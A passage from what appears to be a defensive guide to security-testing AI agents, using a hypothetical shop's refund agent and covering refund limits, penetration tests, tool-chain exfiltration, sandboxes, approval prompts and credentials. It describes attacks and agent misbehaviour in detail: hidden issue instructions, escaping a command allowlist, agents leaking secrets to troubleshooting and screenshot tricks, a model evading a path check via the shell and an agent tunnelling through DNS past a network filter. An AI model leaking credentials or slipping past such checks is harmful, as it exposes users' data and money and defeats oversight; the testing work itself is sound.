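The approval step raises the worst case because it allows refunds above $100, which a shop that sells $400 coffee machines needs. The agent can lose $3,000 of the $8,000 without anyone's approval, while losing the other $5,000 also requires the approver to make mistakes. If larger refunds had no separate daily limit, a careless approver could bring the total back to $250,000.

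Several details can undo a daily limit, and each is easy to test:

- If the count resets at midnight, an attacker can take $3,000 just before and $3,000 just after. A rolling 24-hour window prevents this.
- If each agent has its own count and all twelve agents that share the key can issue refunds, the limit is really $36,000.
- If the service reads the running total before it records the new refund, simultaneous requests can all pass. With $100 left for the day, the tester sends twenty $100 requests at once, and exactly one should succeed.
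- If nobody looks at the ledger over a three-day weekend, the automatic refunds alone can cost $9,000.

An attacker can also use up a daily limit to block refunds for genuine customers. When the total reaches the limit, the service should alert a person and queue later requests. The table leaves out the rule that a refund can't exceed what the customer paid for the order. That rule would cut the loss further, since an attacker would first have to buy something.

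### When the argument is a command

A tool that runs commands is the extreme case, because its one argument can tell the computer to do almost anything. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (May 2026), Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues describe two tests that their team at IBM Research ran in 2025 on proprietary agent products. Most earlier research had examined open-source agents, so they investigated whether products that go through stricter company reviews have the same weaknesses.

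**The GitHub assistant.** The first product helps developers fix bugs in repositories, the project folders on the code-hosting site GitHub. Someone files a bug report, called an issue, and a developer adds a tag that starts the assistant. One group of agents reads the issue and a copy of the code, then proposes a fix. If the developer has switched on editing, a second group writes the change. The testers had the source code and a separate copy of the system, which Eykholt and colleagues say only sped up the work.

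They considered two attackers, a contributor and an owner. The contributor can read the code and file issues but can't change anything. The owner can also change the code in a repository that uses the assistant.

An attacker needed only a contributor's position to corrupt the assistant's advice. The assistant compared each reported error with its copy of the code, but often relied on the report when the two disagreed. A false report could therefore lead it to change its copy to match the supposed bug, which then influenced the fix it recommended. The assistant also posted detailed feedback on failed attempts, so an attacker could practise in a private repository before targeting a valuable one.

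The contributor could also take over the machine. The assistant had a tool for running terminal commands, which its developers had restricted to a list of permitted commands, with some options banned. But two of the permitted utilities, one for editing text and one for finding files, can start other programs through lesser-known features. The developers had banned one such option but missed a similar one. The testers used these gaps to run their own code and open a connection from the assistant's container to a server they controlled. From inside the container, they could reach cloud storage that held copies of other repositories using the assistant.

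The second product, an agent-building platform, lets users assemble chatbot agents from ready-made tools and publish them at a public address. The testers asked whether an ordinary user with a legitimate account could break into the underlying platform. They set aside the case of a user deliberately building a malicious agent, since that was obviously possible.

Testers found two ways to run code in the agent's container. When they asked the agent for code that would open a connection to an outside server, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. Users could also bypass the model by writing their own tools and running them from a debugging page with any arguments they liked. The container had no limits on outbound connections and could access sensitive resources on the host machine. It also held certificates, internal service addresses, and files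 from earlier sessions that another user might have been able to read.

**Why the existing protections failed.** Eykholt and colleagues later asked the development teams what protections they had relied on. The GitHub team said that a user who tags an issue is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But that user may not see everything the agent will read. GitHub shows a formatted version of each issue, and an attacker can use the formatting to hide instructions that remain in the raw text sent to the agent.

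The command list failed because it matched text against patterns, and a command that matches a pattern can do much more than the pattern suggests. Worse, a match with the permitted list skipped the check against the forbidden list, so an attacker could attach a forbidden command to a permitted one. The existing cloud monitoring failed because it looked for suspicious activity from outside, while the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service. The systems also did not always log the agent's own steps.

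Two tests of unnamed products don't show how common such faults are, and the models of 2025 were easier to manipulate than today's. But a better model would not fix the debugging page or the open container. A tester who finds a list of permitted commands should check each command's manual for features that start programs, write files or open connections, and try each one with a harmless marker program. Often the better fix is to replace the terminal with a few narrow functions, such as one that reads a named file, and to run those in a sandbox as well.

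A year later, the same team reviewed the February 2026 code of OpenClaw to see whether agent security had improved. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that takes requests through messaging apps and runs commands on its user's computer. Its developers had added permission lists at many levels, optional containers for tools and a scan of add-on skills. They had also listed formal verification, a mathematical check of the design, for several components, but the repository containing it was no longer available.

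OpenClaw's permission lists applied at four levels (global, agent, session and tool), with complicated rules for which level took precedence, so a user could easily write a policy that didn't do what they intended. An audit of the rules would miss such an error because the policy would still be valid. The main session also ran outside any sandbox by default, with all the user's privileges. This let OpenClaw change its own code and configuration, and Eykholt and colleagues reason that an injected instruction could make it switch off its security features one by one. They infer this from the design and don't report carrying out the attack.

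### Tools that are safe alone

The shop's order lookup and email tool are each safe alone, but together they can send a stranger's address to an attacker. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes how a system can authorise each call correctly and still allow a sequence that does more than any of its rules were meant to permit. *STAC* (2025) built attacks from tool calls that each pass a safety check. According to the *Compositional Policies* paper, these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time across eight models.

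Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since forty tools make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. It's quicker to sort the tools by what they contribute to an attack and then look for routes that combine them. The sorting rule uses SRLabs' three conditions for data theft, a combination that Simon Willison named the lethal trifecta. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned that MCP makes it easy to create this combination by accident, because users mix tools from different suppliers. No single supplier can see all the tools a user has combined.

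| Part of the shop's agent | Reads private data | Takes in outside text | Sends data out or changes something |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ticket itself | Yes, the customer's own | Yes | No |
| Order lookup | Yes | Yes, in gift messages, names and addresses | No |
| Refund | No | No | Yes, it moves money |
| Email | No | No | Yes |

Order lookup fills two of the three columns, so adding email completes the trifecta. The tester should look closely at every "No". For example, the refund tool can also send data out if it has a free-text reference that appears on the customer's bank statement.

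To test the route, the tester puts a unique invented phrase into customer B's order. With customer A's ticket open, the tester asks the tool layer to look up B's order and then to email the result. At least one of the two services should refuse, and the phrase should not appear in any outgoing message. The tester then tries the same route through the model by putting the instruction in a gift message.

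This test exposes a weakness in one of the shop's planned controls. The email service will accept only the address on the ticket, which stops the agent from emailing an unrelated stranger. But if the attacker wrote the ticket, the permitted address is the attacker's own. Only the order API can keep B's record from reaching the attacker this way, by refusing to return it.

Attackers have used permitted destinations to extract data from real products, as in several cases that Willison (2026) collected. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only a short list of addresses, but the list included Anthropic's own service, where an attacker could hold an account and receive the files. Salesforce's agent trusted a web domain that had expired, and security researchers registered it. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval, and opening such an email could load an image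 from an outside server and leak data in the request. Testers should therefore check who else can receive data at each permitted destination.

**A simple rule can over-report risky combinations.** *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of sorting to 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. A skill is a bundle of instructions and scripts that extends an agent. Discarding the skills that a rule flagged individually left 651, which form 211,575 pairs. The rule flagged 22.25% of these pairs as risky together, for instance because one skill could read files and the other could contact the internet. People then reviewed a sample of 200 flagged combinations, with two models suggesting labels. After adjusting for how common each pattern was, the paper estimates that about 18% of the flags were real risks.

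Blocking every flagged pair would mostly block harmless ones, and engineers would soon learn to ignore the rule. But the 18% that pose real risks still amount to about 14,000 patterns in one registry, and scanning skills one at a time would miss all of them. The sorted pairs work best as a list of routes to test.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether models would carry out a risky chain when asked directly. On one group of download-and-run cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 started the chain in all 39 trials, while Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control experiment, models complied most often when no skills were installed. Whether a chain made possible by the installed tools was carried out depended on the model.

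**Where to block a route.** *AGATE* (2026) proposes blocking such chains in the harness, which has access to the order of the calls, unlike a single service. In an example from *ToolGuardian* (2026), a database tool and a GitHub tool each pass review, but the system denies the sequence because it would send sensitive data outside. *AGATE* notes, however, that a harness may not be able to observe what a program or remote service does after the call. For the shop, the harness could refuse any email in a session that has accessed another customer's record, as a second barrier behind the order API.

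### The Rule of Two and its critics

The trifecta covers only the theft of data, so it misses a fraudulent refund. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the idea. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
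- [C] It changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not act without supervision, such as human approval. Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that an attacker tries to turn against its user. The developer can remove A by having the assistant accept mail only from trusted senders, remove B by keeping it away from real data, or limit C by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent may also switch properties once during a session. For example, it can search the web first, then lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems. The tester can check this switch by trying to restore the connection afterwards.

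Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule but pointed out that Meta's diagram labelled the pair of A and C "safe", although an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without any private data. Meta changed the label to "lower risk", and Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher there, replied that B covers access to any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter. On that reading, the refund service counts as B, and the shop's agent has all three properties even without the order lookup. The reply answers Willison's objection, but it makes the rule depend on what a team considers sensitive.

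Memory is another difficulty because the rule counts properties within one session. An agent might read a hostile web page on Monday, save a note, and open private files in a new session on Tuesday with the note still in memory. If nobody counts the note as untrustworthy, each session has only two properties. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, cites a Microsoft analysis that found all three parts of the trifecta in OpenClaw and describes how an attack can survive a restart by altering the agent's memory files. It is safer to give stored text the same label as its source.

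But useful agents often need all three. The shop's agent has to read strangers' tickets, open order records and move money. Meta acknowledges that the rule fits some popular uses badly, such as background work where approval would be disruptive or ineffective. It also says that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. For the shop, the rule is therefore mostly useful for identifying where independent limits have to be strongest.

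Finally, better defences may make the rule unnecessary. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a mode of the company's coding agent in which an automated check, instead of the user, reviews each action. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in this mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. One Anthropic employee suggested that the article should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta".

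Willison would like to believe it but wants independent confirmation. He doubts that any automated check could catch a set-up step that looks routine but runs a stranger's code. The test also used attacks developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, so it didn't show what an attacker could do by adapting to the new system. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. He considers outside communication the easiest of the three properties to restrict without making an agent much less useful.

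### Testing the sandbox

A sandbox restricts outside communication and limits the damage when a tool runs code. The shop's agent can't run code today. If the engineers added a tool that runs short programs to read the spreadsheets customers attach to tickets, the shop would have the same kind of tool that IBM's testers used to get into the agent-building platform.

Four tests cover the weaknesses that Eykholt and colleagues found. The tester runs them from inside the sandbox with a small harmless program, without involving the model.

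| What the sandbox should prevent | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Writes outside the workspace, the one folder the tool may use | Create a marker file elsewhere through each available route | The operating system refuses every attempt and no file appears |
| Outside connections | Contact an unlisted test server by name, by numeric address and through a name lookup | The network blocks and logs all three |
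| Data left between sessions | Leave a marker in files, temporary storage and memory, then start a session for another customer and search for it | The new session finds nothing |
| Access to internal services | Try the stand-ins for internal storage, the administration page and the cloud service that issues credentials | No connection opens, whether or not a password would also be needed |

Tests of file writes need to cover several routes, because a check on one may not cover the others. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) asked three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, to write a marker file outside their workspaces using the file tool, a shell command, a link that pointed elsewhere and a path that led out of the folder. Codex CLI's sandbox and Claude Code's approval prompt held in the normal modes. In the mode that bypasses permission checks, only Gemini CLI's file tool still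 checked the path, and its model got around that check through the shell in all five runs, which a test of the file tool alone would have missed.

NVIDIA also lists blocking writes outside the workspace as a mandatory control. One reason, according to Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows*, which summarizes the NVIDIA guidance, is that some files there run automatically when a user opens a terminal. An agent that can write to one of them can run code later, outside the sandbox.

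Name lookups need a separate test because many network filters don't cover them. To look up a web address, a computer sends the name to a DNS server, and a program can hide data in that name. *Tracekit Box* (2026) cites a September 2026 OpenAI report in which a research agent used this method to reach an outside chatbot, bypassing a network filter that didn't cover lookups. Dartmouth recommends limiting lookups to trusted servers. The list of permitted addresses should also be short, since NVIDIA regards every allowed endpoint as a route by which data could leave.

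A sandbox that passes these four tests may still have a flaw in the software that isolates it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, describes SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that plants known kinds of weakness in containers. Capable models could find and exploit these weaknesses. The tester should therefore also check the container software for missing updates and dangerous settings, and repeat the tests whenever that software changes.

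### What human approval protects

Many teams add an approval prompt to compensate for a weak tool or an incomplete sandbox. The prompt lets a person stop an action before it happens, if they understand the action and are paying attention. Research on coding agents suggests that both conditions often fail.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the system replaced one permission prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

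Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automated check its default, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care. But the figures are consistent with ordinary use, in which Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, although most of those are presumably harmless. When the agent presents a whole plan for approval, users reject 39%. People seem to review more critically when they are asked to approve more at once, and less often.

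Some of the failures come from the approval prompts themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave users too little information, often because it showed a command without making clear how it would affect their files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a long record of approvals doesn't show that the agent has earned trust. One interviewee refused several requests, watched the agent try another approach, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the refusal.

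A better prompt would help the shop's approver. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends restating what the user originally wanted, tying the approval to the exact action, showing the combined consequence of the steps and keeping every claim checkable. For a refund, the screen might show the order, the price paid, the amount requested, the card that will receive it and the customer's other refunds this month. The refund service should supply these facts from its own records, because an attacker who has manipulated the model can control any summary the model writes.

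The approval step needs its own tests:

1. Approve a $150 refund, then change the amount to $900 before the service pays it. The service should refuse.
2. Use the same approval twice. The second refund should fail.
3. Try to approve a refund with the agent's own key. The service should accept approvals only from a named person's account.
4. Leave a request unanswered. It should expire without payment.
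5. After a long run of routine requests, put an obviously false one in the queue, and record whether the approver notices.

The fifth test measures people, so one result is weak evidence, and the approvers should know in general that such tests happen. The limits are still necessary even if the result is good. If the shop's approval step stopped 89% of false requests, an attacker who submitted forty requests for $1,000 each would still get about four past it, or $4,000. If it stopped 13.6%, about 35 would get past, and only the $5,000 daily limit would cap the loss.

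## Testing the credentials the agent holds

A sandbox gives no protection once someone has copied the shop's key to another computer.

### Why a shared, long-lived key is dangerous

*The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* (Winterford, Vakil et al., 2025), a study by the identity-software company Okta, defines a secret as shared if more than one user or place holds it, and as static if it goes a long time without being replaced. The shop's key is both, since twelve agents use it and it lasts a year.

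If twelve agents share a key, it can leak from any of them. If each has a 2% chance of leaking its copy during the year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^12, or about 22%. Giving each agent its own key would not change that probability, but one leak would then expose one agent instead of twelve.

After a theft, the shop may be able to pick out the thief's requests in the log by network address or time of day, but not by the key, because all twelve agents use the same one. Revoking the key would stop all of them at once, so a manager who suspects a leak on a busy Saturday may well risk leaving it active until Monday to avoid an outage.

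*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) calls static API keys an antipattern for agents. Anyone who holds one of these keys can use it, and the key does not identify the holder. Such keys are also hard to replace, because every program that uses a key has to change at the same time.

Teams keep sharing keys because, as Carleton (2026) points out in *Workload Authorization Grant*, the person who creates an agent usually has no authority to issue credentials at the services it will use. Creating an agent takes minutes, but getting a new credential may require a request to another department, so the new agent gets the existing key.

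Often the service an agent connects to offers nothing safer than an API key or a password. Winterford and colleagues examined the published plugins that connect Microsoft's Security Copilot to other companies' security products. Three quarters used API keys, and a fifth used a username and password. Only 5% used OAuth, the common standard for giving a program limited access to an account without sharing its password. These figures date from June 2025, and the mix may have improved since.

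### What recent assessments found

NVIDIA's red team spent six months attacking AI agents that ranged from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes four failures that kept recurring when an agent proved exploitable:

- Too many people could use the agent.
- Its tools could run arbitrary code.
- Nothing restricted its outgoing network connections.
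- It could read secrets in plain text.

NVIDIA calls the lack of access control the most common fault. Several agents held individual employees' credentials and answered any authorised user on the internal network, so one employee could act with another's access. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to attack. NVIDIA gives no counts or rates, so its account shows which faults to look for but not how common they are.

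The testers found secrets in code repositories, settings files, command histories, and files where command-line tools save logins. They also found them in environment variables, which are values the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Engineers often put secrets there to keep them off the disk. That is reasonable when only the company's own code runs in the container, but an agent that can run commands can print every variable with one short command.

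Some secrets leaked even where the network controls worked. The testers couldn't open a connection to their own server, but they could still talk to the agent, and the agent could read its environment. They asked it to run ordinary-looking jobs that were bound to fail, then worked through the errors with it over several messages. Eventually they pretended to discover that the secrets were involved in the failure, and the agent displayed the secrets in its reply. Blocking the chat would have made the agent useless, so the only dependable remedy was to keep the secrets out of its environment.

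NVIDIA ranks its recommended controls roughly by importance. Restricting who can use the agent comes first, followed by a sandbox that the agent can't reconfigure, blocked outgoing connections, and secrets kept in a separate manager that releases each one only to the process that needs it. Using a recent model comes last. With enough time and expertise, the testers could still subvert nearly all the frontier models.

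Okta's threat researchers tested credentials more directly, using OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that IBM's testers also reviewed. In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) built a website for a fictional pie business and told an agent to fill in its inquiry form. Without being asked to, the agent put everything in its credential store into the email address field: an email address, password, API key and GitHub token. But the agent ran on a small model built without the usual safeguards, so the result is weak evidence of how mainstream models would behave.

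A second test used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kirk and Daly assumed that the owner had given the agent full access to a computer and that an attacker had taken over the Telegram account the owner used to control the agent. The attacker asked for an OAuth token but told the agent not to show it in Telegram, because that would be a security risk. The agent instead displayed a refresh token, a long-lived secret that a program can use to get new access tokens, in a window on the computer's screen. The attacker then reset the agent, which erased its memory of what was on the screen, and asked for a screenshot. The agent posted one in the chat with the token visible.

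In other tests, the agents refused. Claude models often detected suspicious questioning and stayed cautious for the rest of the conversation. Kirk and Daly report no success rates, and newer models may well refuse more often. The screenshot attack is still worth copying because each request looks harmless, and the step that would have aroused suspicion is no longer in the agent's context by the end.

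Some faults need no persuasion at all. In February 2026, Microsoft listed ten misconfigurations that it sees in customers' agents, again without saying how often. Five of them concern credentials or who can use them:

- The maker shares the agent with the whole organisation.
- Anyone with the link can use it, without logging in.
- It acts with its maker's own login, whoever is asking.
- Its instructions or actions contain a password or key in plain text.
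- It still works, and still has access, although its owner has left.

Microsoft gives the example of a help-desk agent that a member of the support team connects to a company database. The team member turns off authentication, reasoning that only colleagues will use the agent. By Microsoft's count, this agent has more than half of the ten risks. It's easy to make the mistake of running an agent with its maker's login, because doing so is convenient during development and some tools do it by default. Once the agent is published, every user can reach whatever the maker can.

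The shop's support agent has to accept tickets from strangers, so restricting its users gives limited protection. Restricting users may work better for the other eleven agents. If one of them produces stock reports for warehouse staff, it holds the same key as the support agent but doesn't need to answer anyone else.

### Five tests, in order

The tester runs these tests on the test copy with test credentials. The search comes first because it may find credentials to use in the later tests, and revocation comes last because it ends the access.

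**Search for secrets.** The tester issues the copy a key that contains a distinctive string, runs a few ordinary tickets, and then looks for that string from the agent's own account. The search should cover:

- Files, command history, environment variables and backups.
- The code repository, including old versions of files that someone has since cleaned up.
- The container's settings. Winterford and colleagues show that a standard command for inspecting a container prints secrets passed to it as variables.
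- Logs from the harness, the tools and the services.
- The complete text that the harness sends to the model.

The string may also appear in an encoded form, which a plain search will miss. A second search for common key and token formats can find secrets nobody knew were there. File permissions matter too. Winterford and colleagues found that the default configuration files of three popular AI development programs were readable by every user of the computer.

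The tester then tries to get the key through the chat, using the troubleshooting approach that worked for NVIDIA's team and the screenshot that worked for Okta's. This search shows whether the agent could have found a working credential, which the decoy keys described earlier can't show because they only detect attempts to use a credential.

If the tester finds a real credential, the shop should replace it the same day. Deleting the file isn't enough, because copies may remain in backups and old versions. The tester's notes should give the credential's location and first few characters, never the whole secret.

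**One test checks whether a user can get another user's data.** The tester logs in as customer A and asks the agent for customer B's order. The tester then sends the same request directly to the order API, using the credential that the agent holds while A's ticket is open. The API should refuse both requests.

If the agent uses one shared key for all customers, the API can't block requests for another customer's data, because nothing in the request reliably identifies which customer the agent is working for. The tester should also test the agents that staff use. If a warehouse employee can get customers' addresses from the stock agent, the agent is probably using a login with more access than the employee has.

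A token should specify its audience, meaning the service that may accept it. The tester presents a token for the order API to the refund service, then tries to change an order with a read-only token, and checks that both attempts fail.

A single token requested for two services can carry more permissions than intended. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the standard for trading one token for another, treats such a request as asking for every listed permission at every listed service. Suppose the harness requests "read" and "create" for both the order API and the refund service. The agent only needs to read orders and create refunds, but if the server grants the request in full, it can also create orders and read refund records. Requesting a separate token for each service, with only the permission needed there, avoids this.

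The tester should also check which tokens each tool sends to the services behind it. Kasselman and colleagues advise against tools that pass on the agent's own token, because any service that receives it could use it elsewhere. The stand-in payment service can record the tokens it receives, and the agent's own token should not be among them.

To check whether a token still works after its task ends, the tester copies it during a ticket, closes the ticket and tries the token again. It may work until it expires, which is a common design, or the service may reject it at once. NVIDIA recommends revoking a token as soon as the task is complete. The test should confirm whichever behaviour the shop has chosen.

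The token should also fail after it expires. Many services allow a short margin for clocks that disagree, so the tester tries the token one second after expiry and again several minutes after. The tester also checks for a refresh token, since anyone who steals one can keep obtaining new access tokens. Jones and colleagues note that a server typically doesn't issue a refresh token when a program trades one temporary token for another, and Carleton's proposal forbids doing so.

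To measure how long a token keeps working after it is revoked, the tester runs a small script that calls the order API once a second with a copy of the token. The tester then revokes the token and notes the time. The time from revocation to the last successful call is how long access lasted, to within about a second.

If a tester revokes a 15-minute token one minute after it is issued and it keeps working for another 14 minutes, the API is enforcing expiry but not revocation. This happens because many tokens are signed documents that a service can check without contacting the server that issued them. The service can instead check with that server on every request, which makes revocation almost immediate but adds a delay and another system that can fail. The issuer can also send out a signal when it withdraws access. Kasselman and colleagues require services that receive such a signal to stop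 using cached decisions and tokens that are no longer valid.

The tester repeats the measurement at each service, because one may cache its decisions for longer than another. The tester also checks that the agent cannot obtain a new token and that the other eleven agents keep working. With the shared key, this last check is certain to fail.

Revoking an earlier credential may leave later ones valid because, according to Jones and colleagues, exchanging one token for another creates no tight link between them. If the shop's token for a whole ticket lasts an hour, and the agent can exchange it for a 15-minute token in the final minute, a thief with the first token could have access for almost 75 minutes. Carleton adds lifetimes in the same way for a retired agent, whose access can last for the remaining life of its proof of identity plus the life of any token already issued.

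### Replacing the key with short-lived tokens

The usual alternative gives each agent an identity of its own and issues a narrow token for each piece of work. OpenAI and Kasselman and colleagues describe similar designs. For the cracked kettle, it could work like this:

1. The support agent's container starts. The shop's identity system checks evidence about it, such as which software it is running and where, and issues it a short-lived identity credential tied to a private key.
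2. The customer opens a ticket. The harness obtains a task token that names the agent, the customer, the ticket and the permitted purpose.
3. The model requests an order lookup. Its request contains the order number and no credential.
4. A broker, a separate program outside the sandbox, sends the task token to the authorization server, the system that issues access tokens. It also proves which agent it is acting for.
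5. The server checks the shop's policy and returns a token that lasts 15 minutes, works only at the order API, and permits only reading this customer's orders.
6. The broker attaches the token to the call and passes the order record, without the token, back to the harness.
7. When the ticket closes, the broker discards the token and asks the server to revoke it.

The model never receives a secret, so no prompt can make it reveal one. Kasselman and colleagues require this without exception. This safeguard doesn't protect the order record, which the model has to read to do its job.

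Step 4 is a token exchange. In the standard, the request contains a token for the party the work is done for, and it can include a second token for the party doing the work. It can also specify the target service and the permissions wanted. The standard's example token is valid for one minute.

Jones and colleagues distinguish impersonation, where the service can't tell the agent from the customer, from delegation, where the token names both. With delegation, the log can show that the support agent looked up an order for customer A. The shop should choose delegation, because impersonation would replace a log that shows only a key with one that seems to show customers doing things they never did.

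The broker needs tests of its own:

- Copy the task token to another machine and try to exchange it without the agent's private key. Jones and colleagues warn that if the server doesn't authenticate the program making the request, anyone with a stolen token can trade it for others.
- Ask for permission to issue refunds with a task token that covers only lookups. The server should refuse.
- Make the agent send a request to a server the tester controls. If the broker attaches the token to every outgoing request, the tester will receive it.
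- Send a request that causes an error, and check that the error message doesn't repeat the token back to the model.

A broker also concentrates risk because it can obtain credentials for every agent it serves, so it needs stricter protection than any one of them. If the authorization server is down for more than 15 minutes, all the agents stop. Some suppliers accept only a static key. The broker can hold that key and attach it to requests outside the sandbox, which keeps it away from the model but doesn't make it expire any sooner.

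Token exchange is an established standard, but the rules for agents are still in draft. Kasselman and colleagues' draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, mostly combines existing standards. An IETF working group adopted the draft, and by September 2026 a successor under the group's own name had replaced it. Carleton's exploratory draft, which no working group has adopted, would let a service accept a new agent without registering it first.

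McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing specifications don't define a consistent way to represent who is acting for whom across different types of token. An agent's name could therefore disappear from the logs as a request passes from one service to the next. A tester can check for this by making one request and reading the log of the last service it reaches.

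A participant in a June meeting counted 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months and called the amount overwhelming, according to minutes published by the IETF (2026). The IETF's *WG Review* contains a proposed charter that would formally add the authorization of automated agents to the OAuth group's work. For now, a supplier's claim to follow "the agent identity standard" doesn't mean much, but the five tests apply whichever draft the supplier has in mind.

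### The shared key, worked through

Suppose a thief copies a credential from one of the shop's agents and can request ten records a second. The table compares the current key with separate tokens that expire after 15 minutes, before and after the shop limits each token to one customer.

| | One key for twelve agents | Separate 15-minute tokens | The same, limited to one customer |
|---|---|---|---|
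| How long the stolen copy works | Up to 365 days | Up to 15 minutes | Up to 15 minutes |
| Customer records the thief can copy | All 200,000, in about five and a half hours | 9,000 | One customer's |
| Agents that stop when the shop revokes it | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| What the log can identify | The key | The agent | The agent and the customer |

The token's short lifetime gives only limited protection. A thief who can make 223 requests a second could still copy the whole database in 15 minutes, and one who keeps access to the machine can take a new token whenever the old one expires. Limiting the token to one customer protects the other 199,999 however fast the thief sends requests, provided the order API enforces the limit.

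The shop can make these changes in stages. Issuing twelve separate keys might take an afternoon, and it would let the engineers see which agent made a request and revoke one agent's key without stopping the others. The shop can then shorten lifetimes, and after that limit each token to one customer. Until then, the tester should report the year-long lifetime and the missing customer limit as separate faults, since fixing one doesn't fix the other.

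### When a hijacked agent uses a valid token

An attacker who hijacks an agent doesn't need to steal its token. If a hidden instruction in a ticket causes the model to request a refund, the credential broker will attach a valid token to the request and fetch another when that one expires. By this reasoning, short-lived tokens solve the problem of token theft but do nothing to stop prompt injection.

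A fifteen-minute token lifetime doesn't stop a hijacked agent, because software can do a lot in that time. Any lifetime short enough to stop it would also prevent a normal agent from working. The protection has to come from limiting what the token permits. If an agent is hijacked while handling customer A's ticket, and its token covers only A's orders, it can read those orders but no other customer's. It can still request false refunds, so the shop also needs the refund service's limits.

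Forcing an attacker to work through the agent still provides some protection. When network controls left NVIDIA's testers no other route, they had to keep the agent cooperative, get past filters on its output, and restart sessions after it began refusing. This slowed them down and made their results less reliable. An attacker who has copied a key avoids these difficulties and leaves no trace in the harness.

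A token can also be tied to one transaction. Kasselman and colleagues describe transaction tokens, which a service can use for its internal calls. These tokens fail if anyone changes the transaction's details, such as the amount. If the refund service receives a request for $40, an attacker further along the chain of calls can't change it to $400. But if the hijacked model requested the wrong amount in the first place, the token will contain that amount.

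For larger sums, the authorization server can require a person's approval before it issues a token. Kasselman and colleagues say that a click in the agent's own interface is not enough and that the approval must lead to a grant from the server. To check this, the tester can block the harness's connection to the authorization server, click "approve" in the harness, and confirm that no money moves.

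### A breach through an over-broad grant

OAuth replaces passwords and static keys with permissions that a user can limit and withdraw, but a user can also grant far too much access. In April 2026, the web-hosting company Vercel disclosed a breach that began with such a grant.

In June 2025, Context AI released a consumer product with AI agents that made presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. According to Context AI's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a Context AI customer, but its Google Workspace settings appear to have let an employee approve this access.

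In March, Context AI found an intruder in its cloud systems. It hired a forensic firm, told one customer it had identified as affected, and shut the product down. It learned only in April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken some users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown. Closing the servers removed Context AI's own copies of the tokens, but would not by itself have stopped the stolen copies from working.

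Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there the attacker reached internal systems and decrypted environment variables that customers had stored with Vercel. Neither company explains exactly how a token for an AI tool led to control of the whole Google account.

Vercel refers to the exposed variables as "non-sensitive", meaning that customers had not marked them as sensitive. That setting prevents anyone from reading a variable back later. The exposed variables could still contain API keys, database passwords or signing keys, and Vercel told customers to treat all of these as potentially exposed. It also warned that deleting a project would not be enough, because the stolen secrets might still work elsewhere. Vercel described the number of customers affected as limited, and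 closed the incident on 16 October.

An AI product had collected broad, lasting access to other companies' accounts, and someone stole that access. Neither statement mentions prompt injection or any misbehaviour by a model. Vercel could have tested every agent it ran and still missed this product, because an employee had connected it outside any official deployment.

The shop's tester should therefore ask for a list of outside applications with access to staff accounts, and compare what each can do with what it needs. In *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026) propose a way for an application to obtain such access through the company's own login system. Winterford and colleagues expect this to let administrators set one policy for all staff. Employees could still approve applications by the older route, so the tester should also check the company's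 settings. The tester uses an ordinary test account to try to connect a harmless application that requests every permission. The settings should block the request or send it to an administrator. If an administrator approves it, the tester can then withdraw the grant and measure how long the application keeps its access.

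## Testing the APIs behind the tools

Suppose the shop's website has used the order API for years without an incident. When a logged-in customer clicks "My orders", the site requests only that customer's orders. The API would return anyone's order because it doesn't check whether the order belongs to the customer, but this has done no harm because the site never requests another customer's orders.

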